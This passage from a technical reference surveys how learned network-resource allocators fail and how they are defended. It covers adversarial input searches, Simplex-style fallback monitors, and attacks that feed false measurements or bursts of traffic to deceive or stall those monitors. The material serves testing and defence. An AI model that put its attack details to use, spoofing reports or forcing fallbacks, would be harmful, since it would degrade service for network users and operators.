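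| What the attacker needs | A transmitter near the cell and a way to observe the radio channel | Control of a cell that the network already trusts |
| Who loses | Users of the jammed slices, and the operator if it owes SLA penalties | Neighbouring cells, and possibly the phones that move |
| Does authentication help? | No, because a jammer never connects to the network | Not if the cell has valid credentials |
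| How researchers tested it | Simulation | Simulated radio network with real controller software |

*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, lists two ways to feed false measurements to xApps: faking messages on the E2 link and compromising the equipment that sends them. Authentication and encryption can protect the link against attackers without valid credentials, but they don't ensure that a report is true, because a compromised or dishonest cell signs its false reports with a genuine certificate.

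In later work on a multi-layer defence, Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore add checks that run while the network operates. One program searches incoming messages for known attack patterns, another looks for abnormal measurements, and a third checks that nobody has altered the xApps. They tested these checks on FlexRIC, a working open-source controller, connected to a commercial emulator of base stations and phones. With 500 phones, the checks added less than 80 milliseconds of delay.

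That delay is acceptable for an xApp that uses one report per second, but not for one that acts every 10 milliseconds. Alimohammadi and colleagues let the most time-sensitive xApps read the raw reports without waiting for the measurement check, so false data can affect the fastest decisions.

The response to an alarm can also cause misallocation. Under one suggested policy, the controller discards any measurement that the detector flags and blocks the equipment that sent it if the deviation is large. It doesn't notify an administrator about small deviations, so a cell that sends slightly inflated reports might continue without anyone investigating. Accurate reports from a stadium during a concert could deviate much more, and if the detector flagged them, the controller would block the base station's reports when demand was highest.

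## Searching for valid inputs on which an allocator fails

Before an allocator goes live, operators can find out how it handles unusual traffic by searching for valid inputs on which it does badly. An input is valid if it could occur on the real network, whether a cheat or an honest crowd would send it.

### Why high accuracy says little about rare inputs

Suppose an allocator fails badly on one input in 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 90% chance of finding none of these failures. But a controller that revises its routes every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it would fail this way about ten times a year.

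An average can also hide failures. An allocator that delivers all the traffic on 199 inputs and none on the 200th still averages 99.5% delivery.

The first calculation also assumes that live traffic resembles the test data, which may not be true after a sudden change in demand.

### Why low performance is a poor target

The simplest search looks for the allocator's lowest performance. This leads to links that are down or nearly down, where every method fails. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, present a tool that generates difficult conditions for internet protocols, and they avoid this problem by comparing the tested protocol with a reference. The gap between them is the regret:

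R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(allocator; e)

Here e is a scenario, such as an hour of traffic, and J measures how well a method performs in it. The best reference can be the true optimum or, if nobody can compute that, the best of several known methods. The table gives an invented example in units of traffic delivered.

| Scenario | Best reference | Allocator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link nearly down | 2 | 1 | 1 |
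| Healthy link, demand shifts suddenly | 95 | 60 | 35 |

Searching for high regret would find the second scenario, while searching for low performance would find the first, where even a perfect allocator would deliver only one more unit.

The scale matters too. AdvNet divides the gap by the larger of the two scores, which makes slow and fast links comparable. On that scale the nearly dead link is the worse case, with a gap of 50% against 37%. A search therefore needs sensible limits on the conditions it may try, such as AdvNet's bandwidth range of 1 to 100 megabits per second.

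### An earlier tool for hand-written methods

In *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) built MetaOpt to find such gaps in hand-written methods. One of these methods is demand pinning, which Microsoft uses on its wide-area network. To save computing time, it sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the routes of the larger ones.

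In one example, the threshold is 50 units. Site 1 has 100 units to send to site 2, and site 2 has 100 to send to site 3. Each of those two links can carry 100 units. Site 1 also has 50 units to send to site 3. Because this demand is not above the threshold, demand pinning sends it along the shortest path, which runs through site 2. That leaves only 50 units of capacity for each of the larger demands, so the network delivers 150 units in total. The optimum sends the 50 units on a detour through two other sites and delivers all 250, so the regret is 100 units.

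MetaOpt combines the method and the optimum into one mathematical problem and gives it to a standard solver. On a large network layout, it found demands for which demand pinning fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of the network's capacity. The gap hardly changed when Namyar and colleagues allowed only demands with a realistic pattern, in which few pairs of sites communicate. The bad cases had small demands on long paths, so the researchers changed the method to pin a small demand only if its shortest path is also short. This made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

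MetaOpt needs an exact description of the method it analyses, which is practical for a rule of a few lines but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

### How LENS searches

Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS for allocators that nobody can describe in this way. LENS only needs to submit inputs and see the resulting decisions. For a route planner, an input is a table of how much traffic each site wants to send to every other site. The search works as follows:

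1. LENS starts from a valid table, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning edits several of the demands at once.
2. If the edited table breaks a limit, LENS replaces it with the nearest valid one. For example, if the operator allows only 20 demands above zero, LENS keeps the 20 largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. LENS runs both the allocator and an exact optimiser on the table. The difference in delivered traffic is the policy's reward, so the policy learns which kinds of edit widen the gap.
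4. LENS then works out which demands matter most, freezes them, and continues to edit the others.

To find the demands that matter, LENS replaces one demand at a time with other valid values and measures the gap again. Suppose the gap is 50, and replacing one demand lowers it to 20 on average. That demand gets an importance score of 30, and LENS freezes it. A demand whose replacement leaves the gap at about 50 gets a score near zero and can still change. Freezing the important demands prevents later edits from undoing earlier progress. With this step, LENS found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than ordinary reinforcement learning did with the same search effort.

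Measuring the gap is slow because each measurement requires an answer from the allocator. Measuring it only after every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times faster, but the largest gap found was 13% smaller.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested LMTE, the language-model planner described earlier, and Teal on the layout of B4, Google's private wide-area network. Teal, from Xu, Yan and colleagues (2022) in *TEAL*, is a route planner that combines a neural network with a short optimisation step that reduces overloads. Both planners had more than 99.5% accuracy on test traffic. The table shows the largest regret as a share of the network's total link capacity.

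| Planner | No workload limits | Within limits from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

Language models are evidently not the only planners with this weakness. Without limits, Teal had the larger gap.

The workload limits capped each demand at the largest single demand in the training data and the total at the largest total. They did not restrict the pattern, so LENS could still combine demands in ways that never appeared in the training data. The figures in the last column show that a planner can fail at ordinary traffic volumes, but not how often such patterns would arise.

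LENS searched under a stricter limit for the GPU scheduler, because it had to keep the list of jobs close to examples in the training data. On the test set, the scheduler's total throughput was never more than 4 units below the optimum. Within the limit, LENS found lists for which throughput was over 100 units below the optimum.

The scheduler would probably be easier to exploit than the route planners, because a single customer controls few of the demands on a wide-area network. Someone who submits many jobs to a shared cluster, however, can shape much of the job list.

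### Searching when nobody can compute the optimum

LENS evaluates each input separately, but many controllers make a series of decisions, each of which changes what they measure next. Finding the best possible series is usually impractical. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) therefore compares a learned controller mainly with established methods, whose performance is known to be achievable. Its tool, ReGuard, uses the best-performing method in each scenario as the reference.

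They tested three controllers:

- Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, and so how much of a link it takes. The references are three widely used methods, BBR, Cubic and NewReno.
- Park assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds. The references are three simple rules, such as choosing the server that would finish the job soonest.
- Pensieve chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video. The reference here is a program that knows the bandwidth for the next few pieces in advance.

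A separate reinforcement-learning agent builds each scenario one step at a time. For Sage, it sets the bandwidth, delay and packet loss of an emulated link. ReGuard runs Sage and the references on separate copies of that link under identical conditions, and the agent's reward is the regret. (Hè and colleagues describe AdvNet as a search for poor absolute performance, but AdvNet also scores the gap to a reference.)

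The table shows the average gap to the best reference for Sage and Park.

| Scenarios | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Largest gap found by another search method | 40.7% | 7.1% |
| Found by ReGuard | 63.8% | 43.5% |

For Sage, the other method just tried random conditions, so even a low-effort search found a serious problem. Park's weakness was much harder to find.

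Hè and colleagues summarise the losses of all three controllers as 43% to 64%. The figures for Sage and Park match the ends of that range but measure slightly different kinds of loss. Park's figure appears to measure extra completion time, because its highest value was 204% and a controller can't lose more than 100% of what was achievable.

For Pensieve, they give the gap only on a logarithmic scale, and part of it comes from links that hardly work. In the largest mismatch, Pensieve chose 4,300 kilobits per second when the link could carry only 1 kilobit per second. One second of video would take 72 minutes to download at that quality, and five minutes at the lowest quality, which the reference chose. Neither is watchable, but the regret is very large because the score counts every second of stalling. The reference is also computed with knowledge of the future, so no real controller could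 avoid all of this regret.

### What went wrong in Sage and Park

Sage failed most strikingly on a fast link that occasionally lost packets. It treated the losses as a sign of congestion and slowed down sharply. Its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, which kept sending at close to full capacity.

That is more than the average gap of 63.8% because the two figures measure different things. Sage's score is

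0.60 × throughput + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss

with each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A sender that uses the whole link with no queue and no loss scores 0.85. One that uses 6% of the link under the same conditions scores about 0.29, which is only 66% lower, because an almost empty link has excellent delay.

Sage also recovers slowly. When an emulated link dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11 and needed 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier number. BBR got back to half of its own earlier number in 0.05 seconds. BBR's response to the drop isn't clearly right, since it had about 1,100 packets in transit in the first second, which a link of 5 megabits per second needs about two and a half seconds to carry. BBR did better over the whole scenario because the bandwidth came back, and Sage's large cut would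 have looked sensible if the bandwidth had stayed low.

These tests used one sender at a time, so they show how much capacity Sage wastes but not how much one user could take from another. Hè and colleagues leave fairness between senders to future work.

Park is closer to the allocators in the rest of this reference. ReGuard's scenarios for Park contained no disguised jobs and did not overload the cluster. In one scenario, short bursts of large jobs came before a stream of small jobs that the fast servers could easily have handled. Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, while a rule that assigns each job to the server that would finish it earliest sent 81% of them to fast ones. Across all the scenarios, a single slow server received 76% of the jobs, compared with 6% on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

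### Correcting decisions with readable rules

ReGuard also uses the bad scenarios to build a correction. At each step, it compares the controller's action with that of the successful reference and labels whether the controller should back off, push harder, or continue unchanged. A program then looks for simple conditions that predict the label, each expressed relative to ordinary operation, such as "higher than in 95% of normal measurements".

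One of the rules for Sage tells it to push harder if all of these hold:

- Packet loss has just risen to a level in the top 5% of normal measurements.
- The delay is in the lowest quarter.
- The delivery rate is in the lowest tenth.

This combination suggests that Sage has already slowed down even though there is no queue. The rule raises Sage's sending rate by a fixed, limited step. For Park, the rules instead restrict which servers it may choose in a risky situation, and Park picks the one it ranks highest among the permitted servers. If no rule applies, the controller's own decision stands.

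An engineer can read such a rule and judge whether it makes sense, which is hard to do with a change to millions of neural-network weights. The rules are also fast. Sage alone uses about 41% of the 10 milliseconds it has for each decision, and with the rules it uses 48% to 50%.

The first set of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park on test scenarios that ReGuard had not used to write the rules. They also reduced the small gap on ordinary traces by 19% to 36%. On scenarios from Indago, a different search method, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

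Rules based on one set of failures can leave others uncorrected, so ReGuard repeats the search against the corrected controller. It adds the new failures to the old ones and writes the whole set of rules again. After one, two and three rounds, the average gap that a new search could find was:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

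(Park's starting figure is lower here than in the earlier comparison, and Hè and colleagues don't explain why.)

This is stronger evidence than a test on the original failures, because the search could look for conditions that the new rules missed. But the same kind of search was used each time, and the results for Indago's scenarios suggest that a different kind might find more.

### Why retraining can harm normal performance

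A more common remedy is to train the controller further on the cases it failed. But a neural network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that makes Sage send faster during packet loss also changes what it does on ordinary links, where its behaviour may have been right.

Hè and colleagues found that retraining increased the gap on ordinary traces by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park. For Sage, the gap became about 15 times larger in the worst case, which would take it from 1.7% to roughly 25%.

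Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, had better results with Orca, another learned controller for sending rates. They continued training it on mixtures of ordinary and difficult bandwidth traces, varying the share of difficult ones. The table shows how much of the available bandwidth Orca used.

| Share of difficult traces in training | Use of bandwidth on random traces | Use of bandwidth on a difficult trace |
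|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

When difficult traces made up 20% of the training traces, Orca used 6 percentage points more bandwidth on the difficult trace. At 80%, it did about as well on that trace but used only a third of the bandwidth on random traces. Training only on difficult traces made it worse on both.

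The mixture may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Hè and colleagues describe fine-tuning only on traces from the various search methods, with no ordinary traces, which is closest to the last row of the table. Their results are good evidence against retraining that way, but weaker evidence against retraining with a careful mixture.

Chen and colleagues' result is also less certain than it looks. A 10% share did worse than both 0% and 20%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. They chose the 20% share after seeing how each version performed on the difficult trace, so the improvement may be smaller on new traces. It is also unclear how much retraining reduced performance on ordinary traces. The paper reports the retrained Orca's use of bandwidth on random traces as 90.8% in one place and 94.7% in another, a loss of either five percentage points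 or one. On another set of ordinary traces, queuing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

They don't report a second search against the retrained Orca, so it's unclear whether retraining removed the weakness or moved it somewhere else.

### Whether hand-written methods do better

ReGuard searches for regret, so it picks out scenarios where the learned controller does badly and some established method does well. This is bound to make the established methods look good, so the results alone don't show that operators should go back to hand-written methods.

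Searches aimed at those methods find failures too. Using AdvNet, Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which BBR's throughput fell 79% short of the available bandwidth. Cubic's fell 46% short. They also found two problems in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One made a sender stop completely until a timer expired, and the other could make a sender slow down abruptly and not recover.

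Chen and colleagues searched for a difficult bandwidth trace for each of six controllers, two learned and four hand-written. They then ran every controller on all six traces. The next table compares each controller's use of bandwidth on random traces with its worst result.

| Controller | Random traces | Worst trace | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 |
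| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 |

The learned controllers lost the least and also did best in their worst cases, probably in part because they adjusted their sending rates much more strongly when the bandwidth changed. This helps in this test because the bandwidth could change by as much as 48 megabits per second per step on average, within a range of 1 to 96. LP did poorly partly because it is designed to give way to other traffic.

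The evidence shows that both learned and hand-written controllers have serious failures that a good average hides. These failures occur under different conditions, which allows ReGuard to correct one method by comparing it with others. The evidence doesn't show that learned controllers fail worse than hand-written ones.

### Genuine surges

High regret during a genuine surge isn't always a reason for an operator to replace a learned allocator. It depends on whether any alternative could have responded in time.

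Xu and colleagues explain that speed matters on large networks because cloud providers' wide-area networks, which once carried mostly internal transfers that could wait, now also carry user traffic, which changes quickly. On a layout with more than 1,700 sites, a commercial optimiser running on 16 processor threads needed 5.5 hours to compute one allocation, and the old routes stay in use until it finishes. On traffic collected from Microsoft's network over 20 days, Teal came close to the optimum and was several orders of magnitude faster. It also satisfied 6% to 32% more demand than other fast methods on that layout.

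Suppose a surge lasts an hour, and computing the optimal allocation takes longer than that. The optimum would deliver 100 units, the learned planner delivers 80, and the old routes would deliver 65. The planner's regret is 20 units, but without it the operator would have kept the old routes and lost 35. The best allocation the operator could have computed in time is a fairer reference than the optimum. On a network as small as B4, an exact optimiser is fast enough to use, so an operator could have avoided the losses that LENS found there.

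All of these results come from emulated networks, simulations and recorded or generated traffic. No operator appears to have published a post-mortem of a learned allocator that failed under unusual but genuine load. This may mean that such failures are rare, that few operators let learned systems allocate without other controls, or that operators keep the details private. Without such reports, nobody can say how often the failures these searches find happen in practice.

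### What a search cannot prove

An operator whose search finds a failure knows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds nothing is much less informative, because it may have been too weak. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran LENS on demand pinning, for which MetaOpt can calculate the worst case, and LENS eventually reached the same gap. The best of the traditional search methods, such as random trials and repeated small improvements, found a gap 7.3 times smaller in the same time. An operator who had used only those methods would have thought demand pinning much safer than it is. For a language model, nobody can calculate the worst case to check how close LENS came.

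ReGuard comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee has the same limitation:

regret of the scenario found ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the search fell short of the best scenario it could have found, and δ is how far the reference fell short of the best possible reference in the worst scenario. If the search finds a regret of 40 and the two errors add up to 5, the worst case is at most 45, but if they add up to 50, it could be as high as 90. Hè and colleagues can't measure either error for a real controller, and they say the guarantee holds only if both are small enough. The proofs for the Decima scheduler described earlier do rule out failures, but only within the ranges they cover.

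A failure that the search finds may be smaller than it first appears. Real software behaves differently from run to run, so a search that keeps the highest of hundreds of scores tends to keep one that was high partly by chance. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that their worst scenarios usually scored lower when they ran them again. AdvNet therefore spends the last 10% of its time repeatedly testing the 25 highest-scoring candidates.

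The result also applies only to the version the operator tested. After an update, the operator can search for conditions in which the new version does worse than the old one. Ahmed and colleagues did this with two versions of BBR and found conditions in which the older one was more than five times as fast. An allocator that learns while it runs keeps changing, so a search done before deployment becomes less informative over time.

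## Detecting unusual inputs and switching to a simpler rule

A search for failures before deployment can miss some, so an operator may also want protection while the allocator runs. A common design adds a fallback rule, which is a simple, well-understood allocation method, and a monitor that switches to it when measurements suggest the learned allocator is unreliable. The design also needs a condition for switching back, since otherwise an hour of unusual traffic would disable the learned allocator permanently.

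### Using software that nobody can verify

Engineers can rarely prove that a learned allocator will behave well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, methods for directly checking the neural networks in xApps are less developed than methods for checking simplified models of them. If engineers add a monitor and a fallback rule, they only have to verify those two parts.

Control engineers have used this design, called Simplex, since the 1990s. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component stops it from adding or deleting items and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long,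 the slow program sorts the list.

A decision about resources is harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the next decision. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex software for normal flight and a second controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second controller can handle.

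*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls this set of conditions the recoverable region. It can be smaller than the set of acceptable conditions. Suppose an urgent slice breaks its SLA once 1,000 packets are waiting, and a bad allocation can make the queue grow by up to 100 packets per interval. The monitor checks the queue once per interval, and the fallback rule needs two more intervals to take effect. The queue can then grow by up to 300 packets between a check that finds nothing wrong and the fallback taking effect, so the monitor has to switch at 700. A queue of 900 packets is still within the SLA, but the fallback may take effect too late to prevent a breach.

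### Three warning signals

For most learned network controllers, nobody has worked out a recoverable region. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a monitor that doesn't need one. It estimates whether the controller is in a situation that its training covered. They called the problem online safety assurance and compared three signals:

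- **Unfamiliar states.** A novelty detector learns which region contains most of the training measurements and flags new measurements outside it.
- **Disagreement among policies.** Engineers train five policies on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. If the policies then prefer different actions, the training data evidently didn't settle what to do.
- **Disagreement among value estimates.** A value estimate predicts the total reward that a policy will collect from now on. Engineers train five estimators for one policy, again changing only the random start.

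Rotman and colleagues tested these signals on Pensieve, the learned controller that chooses the quality of each piece of streamed video. Their fallback was a buffer-based rule, which chooses the quality based on how much video the player has stored.

The novelty detector takes as input the average and spread of the ten latest throughput measurements, together with the same two figures from several earlier steps. The fallback takes over only after three alarms in a row. Each piece of video lasts about four seconds, so the viewer may get three badly chosen pieces, or about 12 seconds of video, before the switch.

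For the other two signals, the monitor discards the two outputs furthest from the average and adds up how far the remaining three are from their own average. The table shows an example with invented value estimates.

| Situation | Five estimates | Remaining three | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40, 41, 42, 20, 60 | 40, 41, 42 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 40, 10, 70, −20, 95 | 40, 10, 70 | 60 |

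A policy outputs a probability for each action, so the monitor measures the distance between outputs with a standard formula for comparing probability distributions.

The monitor then calculates the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps, and switches if this variance stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. This rule could miss a network that is consistently unfamiliar, because a disagreement that stays at 60 has no variance.

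### What happened on mismatched data

Rotman and colleagues used six datasets of network throughput, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four that they generated at random. They trained Pensieve on each dataset and tested it on all six, which gives six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. The score rewards high video quality and subtracts penalties for stalling and for changes in quality.

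Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule on all six matched pairs. On mismatched pairs it usually did worse than the rule, and on some it did worse than choosing each quality at random.

To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well on familiar data. On that data, the monitors did better than the fallback alone but worse than Pensieve alone, because each sometimes switched to the fallback unnecessarily.

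On the mismatched pairs, every signal improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores. Novelty detection was the safest, with the highest average and worst-case scores. Value disagreement achieved the highest single score, probably because it lets Pensieve continue on unfamiliar data if the estimators still agree. Policy disagreement did worst, averaging below random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that different policies can be equally good, so policies trained on the same data disagree even in familiar situations. A threshold loose enough to avoid constant switching then misses real problems.

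Novelty detection was also much the fastest, both to train and to run. The detector trained in under eight seconds, while each extra policy took about eight hours and each value estimator about four. A check took 0.5 milliseconds with novelty detection, 3 with policies and 4 with value estimates. These check times don't matter for video, where decisions are seconds apart, but an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds would spend 40% of its time on the slowest check. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that a check can use only the time left after making and enforcing the decision.

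These results are better evidence that Pensieve fails on strange data than of how the signals would rank on real networks. Only two of the 30 pairs combine two real datasets. In the generated datasets, each throughput value is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of a real connection. *NSMA* (2026) also criticises treating a different dataset as a different kind of network. In its tests, learned controllers kept their usual lead on a dataset that seemed hard but failed on one that seemed safe.

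### Unfamiliar does not always mean worse

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between inputs that a model hasn't learned and inputs outside the domain its designers intended. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even if the training data barely contains one. Legitimate traffic surges are often like the rare European sign. An operator wants the allocator to cope with a stadium concert, so an alarm during one indicates a gap in training rather than misuse.

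A novelty detector would also probably have raised no alarm when the language-model scheduler wasted GPUs on job lists close to its training examples.

Even when an alarm correctly flags an unfamiliar input, the simpler rule may do no better than the model it replaces. In *ReForge*, He and Liu (2026) tested Pensieve and several hand-written rules on nine datasets. Pensieve had been trained on five of them, all from 3G networks. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

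| Controller | Familiar 3G | 4G | 5G | Wi-Fi | Norwegian 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (learned) | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 |
| Buffer-based rule | 1.12 | 2.26 | 3.67 | 1.33 | −0.42 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 |
| FDASH | 1.34 | −3.82 | 4.03 | −13.48 | −4.98 |

Both 5G and Wi-Fi networks were new to Pensieve, but switching to the buffer-based rule would have tripled the score on 5G and lowered it by a quarter on Wi-Fi. FDASH, another hand-written rule, was the best of the four on 5G but performed very badly on Wi-Fi. An operator who had tested it only on 3G and 5G would have thought it a sensible fallback.

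He and Liu's system keeps five controllers and chooses among them with a few readable rules. When a new network appears, a language model revises the rules. The system adopts a revision only if simulations show that the average score rises by at least 0.01 and that no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its previous best. The average score over all nine datasets rose from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for RobustMPC alone. The method needs 16 recorded sessions from each new network, so it can't help in the first minutes of a surge.

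### The cost of false alarms

A sensitive monitor limits the damage on strange inputs but uses the fallback more often on ordinary ones. Suppose the learned allocator and the fallback score as follows:

| | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned allocator | 100 | 40 |
| Fallback rule | 85 | 80 |

The monitor correctly switches to the simpler rule on 90% of unfamiliar traffic and wrongly switches on 5% of familiar traffic. This raises the average score on unfamiliar traffic from 40 to 76 but lowers it on familiar traffic from 100 to 99.25. If only 1% of traffic is unfamiliar, the overall average drops from 99.4 to 99.0. The monitor improves the overall average only if more than about 2% of traffic is unfamiliar.

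An operator may still want it, because a short collapse can break an SLA, while a steady loss of 0.75 points usually won't. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting thresholds by explicitly weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload for human reviewers against one another.

### Predicting a broken contract

A monitor can also look at the outcome that the operator cares about. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, built one for a learned slicing policy. The policy tries to use few resources, and a cost records how far each slice's performance falls short. The SLA limits the total cost over a period such as a day. The rule-based fallback takes over when

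cost so far + μ + η × σ ≥ total cost allowed

Here μ is the cost the fallback would probably add by the end of the period, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and η sets how cautious the monitor is. Suppose the SLA allows a cost of 5, the slice has used 3, and the fallback would add about 1, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With η = 1, the sum is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and the learned policy continues. With η = 2, it is 3 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, so the fallback takes over for the rest of the day.

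This resembles Simplex, because the monitor tries to switch while the fallback can still keep the slice within its SLA. On a testbed with real 4G and 5G software, slices broke their SLAs 0.06% of the time while the policy was learning, and they used 61.3% fewer resources than under the rule alone. A learning agent without the safeguards broke them more than 30% of the time. A similar mechanism in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) lowered violations from as much as 15% to about 1%, but resource use was higher whenever the fallback was active.

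In both cases, the danger came mainly from the agent trying out actions to learn, and neither test included an attacker. OnSlicing also uses a neural network to predict the fallback's cost, and that network could be wrong on unfamiliar traffic, just as the policy could.

Some systems intervene without handing control to a simpler rule. *SafeSlice* (2025) replaces a single allocation with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet the delay limits, and ReGuard's rules for risky situations take a similar approach. *SlicePlanner* (2026) also checks the results after a change and can undo the change.

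### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it had taken over. That may be acceptable for the rest of a flight, but a network has to run for years.

Returning control as soon as the alarm stops can cause rapid switching back and forth. In the queue example, the fallback would take over at 700 packets and hand back at 699, and the learned allocator might push the queue straight back to 700. Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for some time ahead and return control only if doing so would not trigger another switch. More simply, it can wait until the system is well clear of the trigger, for example until the queue falls to 400. In their experiments, which included a small ground vehicle and an artificial pancreas, the exact margin made little difference. A simulation of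 a whole mobile network would be less reliable, so the margin is probably more practical for an operator.

Other systems add delays:

- *ANT* (2021), which switches between streaming models, classifies the network every 20 seconds and accepts a new result only if it matches two of the past three.
- He and Liu's rules change controllers only if the new one scores higher by a margin and the current one has handled a minimum number of pieces.
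- *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) keeps each decision in place for at least eight seconds, because a change takes an estimated seven seconds to work its way through the control loop. With a shorter wait, the system could react to measurements that don't yet reflect its last decision.

An attacker can also exploit a minimum wait. If each switch to the fallback lasts at least eight seconds, someone who can trigger it with a one-second burst could keep it active most of the time by sending a burst every ten seconds. As with the bursts that leave idle servers behind, the attacker sends traffic only briefly, but the effect lasts longer.

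The learned controller can keep training while the fallback is in control, but the results depend on which examples it trains on. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training controllers to balance a pole. In the first, they replaced each unsafe action in the training examples with the fallback's safe one, and the resulting controllers took unsafe actions in all 1,000 tests. The controllers took no unsafe actions when the examples kept the unsafe action and gave it a large penalty. Apparently, a policy doesn't learn to avoid mistakes if its training never includes their consequences.

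### When the monitor reads false measurements

All of these monitors need correct measurements. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the full state of the system. In a mobile network, many measurements come from phones, so an attacker who owns phones could send false ones.

The problem appears with just two sensors. Suppose both measure the load of the same cell, and the monitor should switch to the simpler rule at 80%. One sensor reads 60% and the other 95%. If one of them is reporting a false value, the readings alone are not enough to identify which. The monitor must either ignore a possible overload or interrupt an allocator that may be working well.

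With a third sensor, the monitor can identify the true load if at most one of the three is wrong. If two read 60% and one reads 95%, the load is 60%, because at least one of the two matching sensors must be correct. But two wrong sensors could give the same reading and outnumber the correct one. In general, q wrong sensors can produce q matching false readings, so the monitor needs at least q + 1 correct sensors, or 2q + 1 equivalent sensors in all.

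Real measurements are seldom copies of each other. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extends the argument to a network where load from one cell spills into its neighbours. A counter in one cell then gives some information about the others, if the monitor tracks it over time and has a model of how load spreads.

His theorem applies to a monitor that interrupts the learned controller only when the network has really left its normal range. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if the measurements left after removing any 2q channels still determine the load of every cell. The proof assumes noiseless measurements, an immediate switch, and a learned controller that can push the network into the hidden overload.

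The number is 2q for the same reason as with equivalent sensors. The attacker controls only q channels, but can set their readings so that the full set of readings also fits a case where a different q channels are corrupted. Suppose two of four equivalent sensors are corrupted and read 60%, while the other two correctly read 95%. The monitor can't distinguish this from a true load of 60% where the sensors reading 95% are the corrupted ones. Removing all four channels leaves no readings to distinguish the two cases.

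Al-Eryani demonstrated the attack on a simulated ring of six cells, with six channels of measurements from phones and two trusted counters inside the base stations. This network could tolerate one corrupted channel. The table shows the results with two corrupted channels, depending on how the monitor handled conflicting explanations. The last column shows the largest deviation from the target load, and overload begins at 1.

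| How the monitor decides | Switch to fallback | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Fits one estimate to all measurements | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches whenever the explanations conflict | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches if any possible explanation is past the trigger | Step 13 | 0.58 |

The method in the last row can't miss an overload as long as the true state is among the explanations it covers. However, it sometimes switches to the fallback unnecessarily, and may have to run it permanently if the measurements leave too much uncertainty about the true state. Fitting a single estimate, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, happened to withstand this attack but doesn't guarantee that overloads will be caught.

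The attacker also needs a very accurate model of the network. When Al-Eryani introduced a 1% error into the attacker's model, the deception became detectable in 92% of trials. An error of 0.5% made it detectable in 76%.

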